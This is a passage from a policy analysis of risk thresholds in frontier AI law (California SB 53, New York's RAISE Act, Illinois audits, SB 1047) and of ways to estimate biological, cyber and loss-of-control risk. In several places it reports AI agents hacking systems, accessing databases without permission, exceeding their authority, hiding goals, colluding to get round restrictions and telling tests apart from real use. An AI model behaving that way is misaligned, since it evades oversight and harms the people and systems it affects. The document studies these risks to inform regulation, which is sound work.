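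According to Counsel Stack, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

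California's law sets only half of a risk threshold, because it gives a figure for severity but describes likelihood only as "material". One developer might consider a 1-in-100 chance of such a severe incident material but not a 1-in-10,000 chance, while a more cautious developer would count both.

The law's severity figure still matters, because a company's existing thresholds may not cover everything the law does. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count as a catastrophe under California's law but fall well short of severe harm as OpenAI's framework defines it.

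The definition also settles part of the argument about marginal risk by excluding information that people could already find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The Code is more lenient on one point, since it exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable model's weights are already free to download.

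A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document or report an incident, or making materially false statements about its risks. Because breaking a framework can bring a penalty, Kodama and Chen call the commitments in it legally binding. A $1 million penalty is small for these companies, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

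A developer can also change its commitment. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that safeguards will block 95% of attempts to get help with a pathogen. In the earlier worked example, that left the risk at five times the limit, but SB 53 allows the developer to release the model because it kept its promise. If the safeguards block only 90% and the developer releases the model anyway, it has broken its framework and risks a fine. If it first lowers the promise to 90%, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the release would seem to be lawful. In Europe, the developer would have to conclude that 90% was enough and explain why to the AI Office.

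Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards the omission as a mistake. The law's definitions help explain why the hack was not covered. An intrusion that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage usually does not count as a "critical safety incident" unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

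### New York and Illinois

New York came closest to banning dangerous releases. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be amended. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendment she signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law and dropped the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

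Hochul had a point, because a ban on "unreasonable" risk that gave no figure would leave companies guessing how a court might interpret it. Legislators could have specified how much risk was unreasonable, but they removed the ban instead, probably because nobody was ready to defend a number.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its wording on thresholds almost exactly, but it is stricter in some respects. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which should make it harder for developers to rely on vague promises. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules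 to implement it.

A large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file with that office before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A company that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

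Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law's definition of catastrophic risk and its penalties match New York's. The filing requirement begins in January 2027, and developers must have a framework and an annual audit from January 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, sees the unredacted documents, and receives the same fee whatever it finds. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

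The audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. In the pathogen example, an auditor could discover that the safeguards blocked 90% of attempts when the developer's framework specified 95%, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to find out. But the auditor would have no standard by which to object that 95% was too low. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, would go further and have licensed outside organisations assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate.

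None of the three state laws bans releasing a model for being too dangerous. But if a developer promises in its own framework not to release a model above some threshold, releasing one is a violation punishable by a fine.

| Law | Who writes the threshold | Who reviews it | Can anyone refuse a release as too risky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | The provider | Usually the provider; an outside body for some products | The provider must hold back; an outside body can withhold certification where the Act requires it |
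| EU Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | The provider, before release | The AI Office receives the framework and the reasons for proceeding | The provider must, by its own criteria; the Commission can intervene |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | No required reviewer | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer, "in detail" | No required reviewer; a state office oversees the law | No; only a missing filing bars deployment |
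| Illinois (framework and audit from 2028) | The developer | A yearly independent auditor, for compliance only | No; only a missing filing bars deployment |

### SB 53 after a year

Singer and colleagues write that in the year after California passed SB 53, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, dangers that had until then been hypothetical. They call the law a "critical first step" that has already served as a model for New York and Illinois, and say that further measures should follow.

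Alongside its praise, it lists what California still needs to do. The state has to strengthen the network of people able to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The first two are the "verify" half of "trust but verify". If the state isn't learning enough about incidents, the law isn't yet producing all the evidence that was supposed to justify leaving out a numerical risk threshold.

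Much will depend on how officials apply the law. Singer and colleagues highlight decisions about which companies to cover, how much detail to require in frameworks, and how to sort incident reports. A lenient official might accept both a framework that describes a threshold as "significant uplift to malicious actors" and one that names a test and a passing score, but only the second would let anyone check later whether the developer had followed it.

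Some of the study's contributors now work for organizations with a stake in the outcome. One is at Anthropic, and another is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires. An adviser has moved to OpenAI. These moves came after the work was done and partly reflect how few people know the subject, but they are a reason to give the study's criticisms somewhat more weight than its approval.

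SB 53 has a narrow procedure for learning from experience. *California § 22757.14* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". New definitions could bring more companies under the law without changing how much risk any of them may accept. The Governor of California published recommendations in November 2026 that would go further by having the state set baseline standards.

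The sponsor of the RAISE amendment has proposed moving more directly from disclosure to a public threshold. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), which he introduced in May, would give the new office until July 2028 to set minimum standards for frameworks that "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult developers, academics and civil society, and review the standards every year as the science changed. It would also have to decide what level of risk is unreasonable, which all of these laws have so far left to the companies.

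## The case against a precautionary requirement

If a public office set a limit on catastrophic risk, it would see the harm from models it let through far more easily than the harm from models it held back. The victims of an AI-assisted attack could be identified, but nobody could identify the patients who would have lived if a useful model had come out six months earlier. Opponents of a precautionary requirement expect this imbalance to make regulators too strict.

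### Delay also costs lives

Some invented figures show how large the hidden cost could be. Suppose a model would help researchers develop a medicine that saves 10,000 lives a year, and a safety rule delays the medicine by six months. The delay costs 5,000 lives. Suppose also that the model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, ten times the limit in the earlier worked example. Over six months the expected deaths come to

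0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500

so the rule costs ten lives for each one it saves. Security tools raise the same problem. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems before criminals break in, and keeping it off the market leaves that hospital exposed.

Sunstein turned this point into an objection of principle in 2003. If regulators must block anything that might cause serious harm, they have to block the model, because a terrorist might misuse it. They also have to block a ban on the model, or another year of testing, because people might die without the medicine. Strict approval of new drugs protects some patients from bad medicines and denies others good ones. Restricting nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal. Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems usable as a guide only because people notice some risks and neglect others. They do this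 partly because they fear losses more than they value gains, and partly because vivid disasters come to mind easily.

Sachs's version of the principle avoids the paralysis because its presumption applies only to a firm that wants to sell a dangerous product. Sunstein could fairly reply that this settles the matter by definition. A better reason to treat the two kinds of error differently is that society can recover more easily from a late medicine than from a catastrophe, and Sunstein partly accepts this. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he endorsed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. His argument is therefore very strong against a rule that covers every risk, but much weaker against a risk limit for mass-casualty attacks.

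Advocates can also reply that a limit on general release need not stop supervised use. If drug researchers and hospital security teams had the model during those six months, society would keep much of the benefit. But this wouldn't help the many people whose uses no official had thought of, and defenders of free innovation care most about them.

The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 as a replacement for precaution. Under it, decision-makers would count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms and treat natural dangers, such as disease, on the same basis as technological ones. Whoever proposes a restriction would bear the burden of proof. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a similar default under the name "permissionless innovation". *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) quotes a 2016 passage in which Thierer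 argues that experiments should continue unless somebody makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. He worries that building policy around worst cases will prevent the best outcomes from ever happening.

Dealing with problems later works well for a recruitment tool that turns out to be biased, since its maker can correct it and compensate the applicants, but it works badly for a pandemic or a model whose weights anyone can download. Thierer's exception for serious harm might cover such cases, but someone outside the company would have to make the compelling case it requires, using evidence that the company mostly holds.

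### A cost-benefit rule

Many critics accept that governments should sometimes stop a release, but would have them compare its costs with its benefits. The simplest version allows a release if

probability of harm × cost of harm < benefit

The break-even probability is therefore the benefit divided by the cost of the harm. For a model worth $10 billion to society that might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, it is

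$10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.001

or 0.1%. A fixed limit ignores the benefit, so it can go wrong in both directions. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 over a model's lifetime. It would block this model at a risk of 1 in 2,000, although the expected harm is $5 billion and society would come out $5 billion ahead. The same limit would let through a novelty chatbot worth $100 million at a risk of 1 in 20,000, although the expected harm is $500 million.

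This argument seems right, and it gives a legislature good reason to consider benefits when it chooses a limit. But it has a practical weakness as a rule for individual releases, because the developer would supply the estimates of both benefit and risk, and could obtain approval for a more dangerous model by promising more cures.

Irreversibility also changes the answer. Suppose the $10 billion model has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a 1% risk of the catastrophe. The average risk is 0.05%, so under the simple rule it should be released. But suppose also that six more months would reveal which kind of model it is, and that a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the risk fall in those months.

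| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to recall the model | 10 − 5 = $5 billion |
| Wait six months, then release only if harmless | 0.95 × 9 = $8.55 billion |
| Release now, withdraw after six months if dangerous | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 9 = $9.05 billion |

Waiting is much better than an irreversible release because it preserves the option not to release. A reversible release is slightly better than waiting. Economists Arrow and Fisher described this "option value" in 1974, when they asked whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. Kaivanto also cites later work by Gollier and colleagues, who found that under certain assumptions greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter early measures. The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If the tests were no better after six months, society would have given up the benefits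 of an earlier release for little or nothing.

The rule also needs a probability, and experts may disagree about it by a factor of thousands. If one expert puts the risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100, the break-even point of 0.1% lies between them and the rule gives no clear verdict. Averaging the two helps less than it might seem. Even if the regulator gives the pessimist only a tenth of the weight, the average is about

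0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

which is the break-even point again. The pessimist's figure determines the result almost alone. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) suggests that when nobody understands the outcomes or the probabilities well, decision-makers should weigh the worst case of releasing a technology against the worst case of withholding it, including the lost benefits. On this view a government should prevent a release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. That is surprisingly close to precaution for the American Enterprise Institute, though it leaves the hard judgement to whoever decides what is prudent.

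### Whether precaution and innovation conflict

European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013, under which lawmakers should fully assess how a new rule affects innovation. Some critics see it as a lobbying tool to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the innovation and precautionary principles are compatible, because under both a regulator should consider the consequences of two mistakes, blocking something safe and allowing something harmful.

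He borrows his method from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on noisy evidence. The regulator should block a model when the test results are more likely to have come from a harmful model than from a safe one by at least this factor:

(chance it is safe ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly allowing)

Suppose 1% of models of a certain kind are harmful. If wrongly blocking a translation tool and wrongly allowing it would each cost $3 billion, the factor is 99 × 1 = 99, so the regulator should block the tool only if the test results are at least 99 times likelier to have come from a harmful model than from a safe one. If wrongly blocking another model would cost $10 billion and wrongly allowing it would cost $10 trillion, the factor is 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1. The regulator should then block the model unless the results are at least ten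 times likelier to have come from a safe one. Weighing the costs therefore puts the burden of proof on the second model's developer, even if nobody has adopted that as a principle.

When the factor is extremely low, the regulator should block the innovation whatever the current tests show, a rule Kaivanto identifies with weak precaution. When it is extremely high, the regulator should allow the innovation at once, as the weak innovation principle recommends. In between, he recommends waiting and monitoring, ideally in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial of limited length and scale. Poor tests make the two extreme answers more likely. If the tests carry no information, even a slight difference between the two costs determines whether the regulator should block or allow the innovation. Kaivanto expects people who distrust the science to split between those who want to shut AI innovation down and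 those who want no restrictions.

Kaivanto's reconciliation helps less with frontier models than with narrower products. A regulator can list what might go wrong with software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has too many uses and misusers for anyone to list the costs. For this reason, Kaivanto thinks applying his sandbox reasoning to such models would be over-reach. He also concedes that interest groups would fight over every number. He excludes strong precaution, which he says may treat some values as beyond any trade-off, and versions of the innovation principle that treat innovation the same way. A precautionary requirement fits his argument only if the legislature weighed costs when it set the limit and will consider changing it.

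### The trouble with "as far as possible"

Some laws require companies to make risk as low as they can, without specifying how low that is. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, would have required providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this duty was unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard and the draft didn't say when it could stop.

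Their evidence comes from medical devices. The Commission took the phrase from European device law but left out that law's definition, which tells manufacturers to reduce risk only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission had also objected in 2010 to an international standard that let device makers consider cost, and a later version excluded "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document, where inspectors wouldn't see them. In practice, manufacturers could satisfy this very strict duty by showing that their safeguards were "state of the art", which seems to have meant roughly what the rest of the industry was doing.

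Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a duty of reasonableness, from negligence law. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, what precautions cost and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. For example, a speed limit of 5 km per hour would save many lives, but cars would lose most of their usefulness. A duty of reasonableness can also be stricter than a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible". A reasonable provider does not sell a system that remains intolerably dangerous after the provider has done everything feasible.

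They acknowledge the main objections to their proposal, which are that people disagree about how to weigh the factors, that even judges find it difficult, and that a company has an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. So they want regulators to give detailed guidance and the people affected to have a say. Without these substantial additions, a reasonableness test would return the decision to the developer.

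The final Act, adopted in 2024, partly relaxed the requirement. "As far as possible" became "as far as technically feasible", as the European Parliament had proposed, and providers must adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures. The article now covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, a limit that came from the Council, which represents the member states. But legislators dropped "reasonably" from the Parliament's phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and the duty to reduce risk through design still doesn't mention cost.

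A numerical threshold largely avoids this objection, because a developer below the limit knows it can stop reducing risk. An operator between Britain's two nuclear thresholds must keep reducing risk, but only until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate. The objection would apply again if a legislature set the limit so low that no developer could show that it had met the limit.

### Foreign rivals and small developers

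When a country holds back its own models, companies elsewhere can still release theirs. If a Chinese company releases an equally capable model a few months later, the public faces much the same danger, and the cautious country has lost sales, influence and perhaps a military advantage. President Trump has cited competition with China as a reason to speed up AI development and called appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

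How much a domestic limit achieves depends on how close foreign rivals are and how careful they are, so the objection is strong when they are close and reckless. But rivalry is also one of the reasons to have a rule. Kaivanto cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams racing to build AI have an incentive to skimp on safety to win. A national rule removes that incentive among domestic companies, and if it also requires them to secure their model weights, foreign rivals will find it harder to steal models they cannot yet build.

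Fixed costs burden small companies most. If proving safety costs $5 million, that adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.05% for a $10 billion one. A strict enough limit could also amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw released copies.

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how a legislature might handle both problems. It would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical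 infrastructure or from certain crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill set no probability threshold and required no licence, but developers would have had to take reasonable care, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and be able to shut their models down.

The bill would have exempted most small developers. It initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that adapted somebody else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled, which helped developers who publish weights. They still had to consider the risk from modified copies, and it is hard to see how a bill about catastrophic misuse could have excused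 them from that. Business opponents still objected. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said after the veto that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as its global hub.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where a system was used, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. And he wanted the rules to rest on better evidence, the objection that later shaped SB 53. He did not argue from competition with China or the burden on small developers. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before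 acting.

Newsom's point about small models is reasonable, but it is an argument for a broader law, which would burden more developers. His preference for regulating uses fits the 17 bills on generative AI, covering subjects such as deepfakes, that he had signed in the previous 30 days, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Regulating uses works less well against catastrophic misuse, because a terrorist would not register as a high-risk user. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody can enforce restrictions on what people do with a model that its developer built unsafely. Newsom's demand for evidence is stronger, though a later analysis for the California State Assembly warned that waiting for evidence could make a sudden danger impossible to reduce. Scott Wiener, the bill's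 author, said the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

Two years later, Newsom supported much of what he had vetoed. In September 2026, after that year's hacking incidents, he ordered state agencies to draft rules for outside evaluation and an emergency "kill switch", both similar to parts of SB 1047. He had objected that the bill covered only the largest models, and the recommendations of November 2026 would apply baseline standards to every AI company. On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

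Neither the Governor of California's summary of the recommendations nor Johnson's longer list includes SB 1047's ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk.

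## Can the risk of an AI model be estimated well enough to test it against a threshold?

SB 1047 had no numerical risk threshold. Such a threshold would be useful only if someone could estimate a model's risk closely enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit. Since 2025, researchers have published the first detailed attempts to estimate the risk from biological attacks and cybercrime. For biological attacks, their central estimates are fairly close together, but the top of the range around each estimate is typically 30 to 100 times the bottom.

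Whether a risk estimate is good enough depends mostly on where the limit is. An estimate that runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 is precise enough to show that a model exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000, but not to show whether it exceeds a limit of 1 in 100.

### What each method can supply

Capability tests are cheap and quick, but they measure the risk of harm only indirectly. A developer can put virology questions or hacking exercises to a new model within days, and low scores used to be good evidence that a model was of little use to an attacker. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial with novices described below, explains in a post for METR (2026) why this stopped working. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score shows that a model might be dangerous, but not how much it would help someone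 who has never worked in a laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in prompting can alter the scores, and that developers have little guidance on how to use the scores in a risk estimate.

Controlled trials directly measure how much an AI model helps people perform a task. Researchers randomly give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. But these trials are slow, and no ethics board would approve one in which people tried to complete an attack.

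Someone still has to supply the probabilities for a fault or event tree, but drawing the tree is useful even without good numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack in which attackers without AI almost always fail at one step, moving through a large codebase. Testers would then know to concentrate on that step.

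Most of the probabilities come from experts, because AI has so little history. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses structured expert judgement, but its experts can draw on decades of experience with reactors.

Incident data could eventually replace some of this guesswork, at least for common harms such as fraud. But victims often conceal attacks, and failed attacks mostly go unrecorded. Koessler and colleagues also point out that governments, rather than AI companies, hold the intelligence on terrorists and society's weak points.

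### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest experimental evidence on biological misuse. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

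The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

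The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't prove that the models were no help.

Other measures suggest that AI may have been some help. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. The researchers also pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups named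 YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is more informative about the absolute size of the effect. A standard approximation from the same counts suggests that AI raised the success rate on the core tasks by no more than about 7 percentage points. A very large effect was therefore unlikely for the models and users in the trial over its eight weeks.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. By December 2026, every model in it was more than a year old, and people had had longer to learn how to use such tools. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. Many attackers might fail at these tasks even with a better model. Nor did the trial test whether AI helps trained biologists design something new. Hong and colleagues warn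 against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Repeating the trial before every release would be difficult. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, to check whether the cheaper tests developers run in between are reliable. He would accept the delay only where a company can still tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are bad.

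The tests developers can fit in before a launch are much smaller. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which novices had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus, using either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The sample was small, the result was not statistically significant, and one participant was a large outlier. The developer still concluded that neither model gave novices material help. That might be true if all the plans were poor, but comparing two models cannot by itself show that both are unhelpful.

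### Putting numbers on biological risk

A trial result still has to be converted into a risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts this for one scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. His model has six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
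- the effect of obstacles such as the police and checks on DNA orders
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He took the inputs from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. He then asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The trial data plausibly allow an increase of up to 7 percentage points in the share of graduates able to make such a virus, less than the 10 in his scenario, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached his threshold.

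Other researchers surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, about similar events. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters. Its scenario included a model that matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people before the results of the 153-novice trial came out, and 65 of them again afterwards. They asked what participants would conclude if a later trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without.

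| Source | Event | Yearly chance without the AI capability | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| 2025 survey, median expert | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

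The brackets in the table give 90% ranges. The events and the assumed capabilities differ, but all four increases are between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. That is 40 to 120 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, so a model with such capabilities and no safeguards would exceed that limit by any of these estimates.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti's reviewers were commenting on his analysis, which may have pulled their figures towards his. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both of the larger surveys and helped with his. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, its summary of the 2025 survey, documents part of this involvement. Individual estimates also differed far more than the medians did. In Parry and colleagues' first round, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another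 quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher.

Parry and colleagues also checked some of the forecasts against a real result, which is rare in this field. The median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The median virologist expected 40%, while the median superforecaster expected 16%. This suggests that knowledge of viruses is not enough to predict what novices will do with a chatbot, though with only 17 virologists in the sample, it doesn't prove that specialists forecast worse. After seeing the result, 26 people lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

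### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Cyberattacks happen every day, so their risk should be easier to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They calculated the expected yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

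Because the formula multiplies its four factors, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in damage. If AI increased each factor by half, the damage would be about five times as high.

To find out how the factors depend on AI, the researchers used scores on two sets of hacking tasks and asked experts what attackers could do with a model that had solved tasks of a given difficulty. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. For one scenario, ransomware against a small company, each expert had to make 50 estimates and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts.

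In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the damage appeared to fall, and Murray and colleagues think this was partly due to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty. In the small-company scenario, where they could compare human and simulated experts, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could get past the model's safeguards, so their figures do not measure the residual risk that a threshold would limit.

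Even so, publishing numbers showed where the experts disagree. They agreed much more closely on the chance that a step in an attack succeeds than on quantities such as the number of attackers. A regulator that wanted better estimates of cyber risk could start by collecting data on quantities of the second kind.

The risk of losing control of an AI is even harder to estimate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about its likelihood, though it judged that AI was not yet capable enough for it to happen. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel treated the largest of the 2026 incidents with AI agents as an early warning and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

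That paper models an agent's work as a series of steps. At each step, the agent might stop safely or exceed its authority. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of stopping safely is 0.2% per step and the chance of exceeding its authority is 0.01%. If the agent runs until one of these happens, it exceeds its authority in about 5% of runs, but a test that ends after 100 steps would put the figure below 1%.

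Even a well-measured escape rate does not give the probability of a catastrophe. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a score meant to predict dangerous behaviour, such as hiding a goal or cooperating with other AI systems to get round restrictions. Because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, the researchers checked the score against simulated failures in contained environments. A good result would show that the score predicts behaviour in simulations. That would help in comparing models, but it would not give a yearly probability of disaster.

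### Why an estimate may mislead

Nobody has a record of the worst events to check an estimate against, a problem that predates AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year falls inside that range, so the estimate can't show whether the risk is above or below the limit. Other experts disputed even the range.

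Attackers also respond to what defenders do, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cyber risk models based on past data quickly become obsolete as a result. Unlike an aircraft valve, a criminal will look for faults that the engineers missed, trying several models, sharing the tricks that work and abandoning the routes that a company has blocked.

Tests can understate what a model will do in use. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will. They also find that most assessments test a model by itself, although many people now use several AI systems together. A model that fails a biology test alone might pass it with a specialised design program and a second model to check its work.

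Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarises the report's February 2026 finding that models were learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. More testing reduces the error that comes from a small sample, but it doesn't help if the model behaves well in every test and badly afterwards.

Uncertainty also makes it easy for companies to act on their incentive to report low numbers. Halving three inputs that are multiplied together, while keeping each within a plausible range, cuts the estimate to an eighth. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the definition of the harm matters too. If one conversation in a billion leads to serious harm, the risk per conversation seems negligible, but the chance of at least one such harm in a year with three billion conversations is about 95%.

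### How a tenfold error reverses a decision

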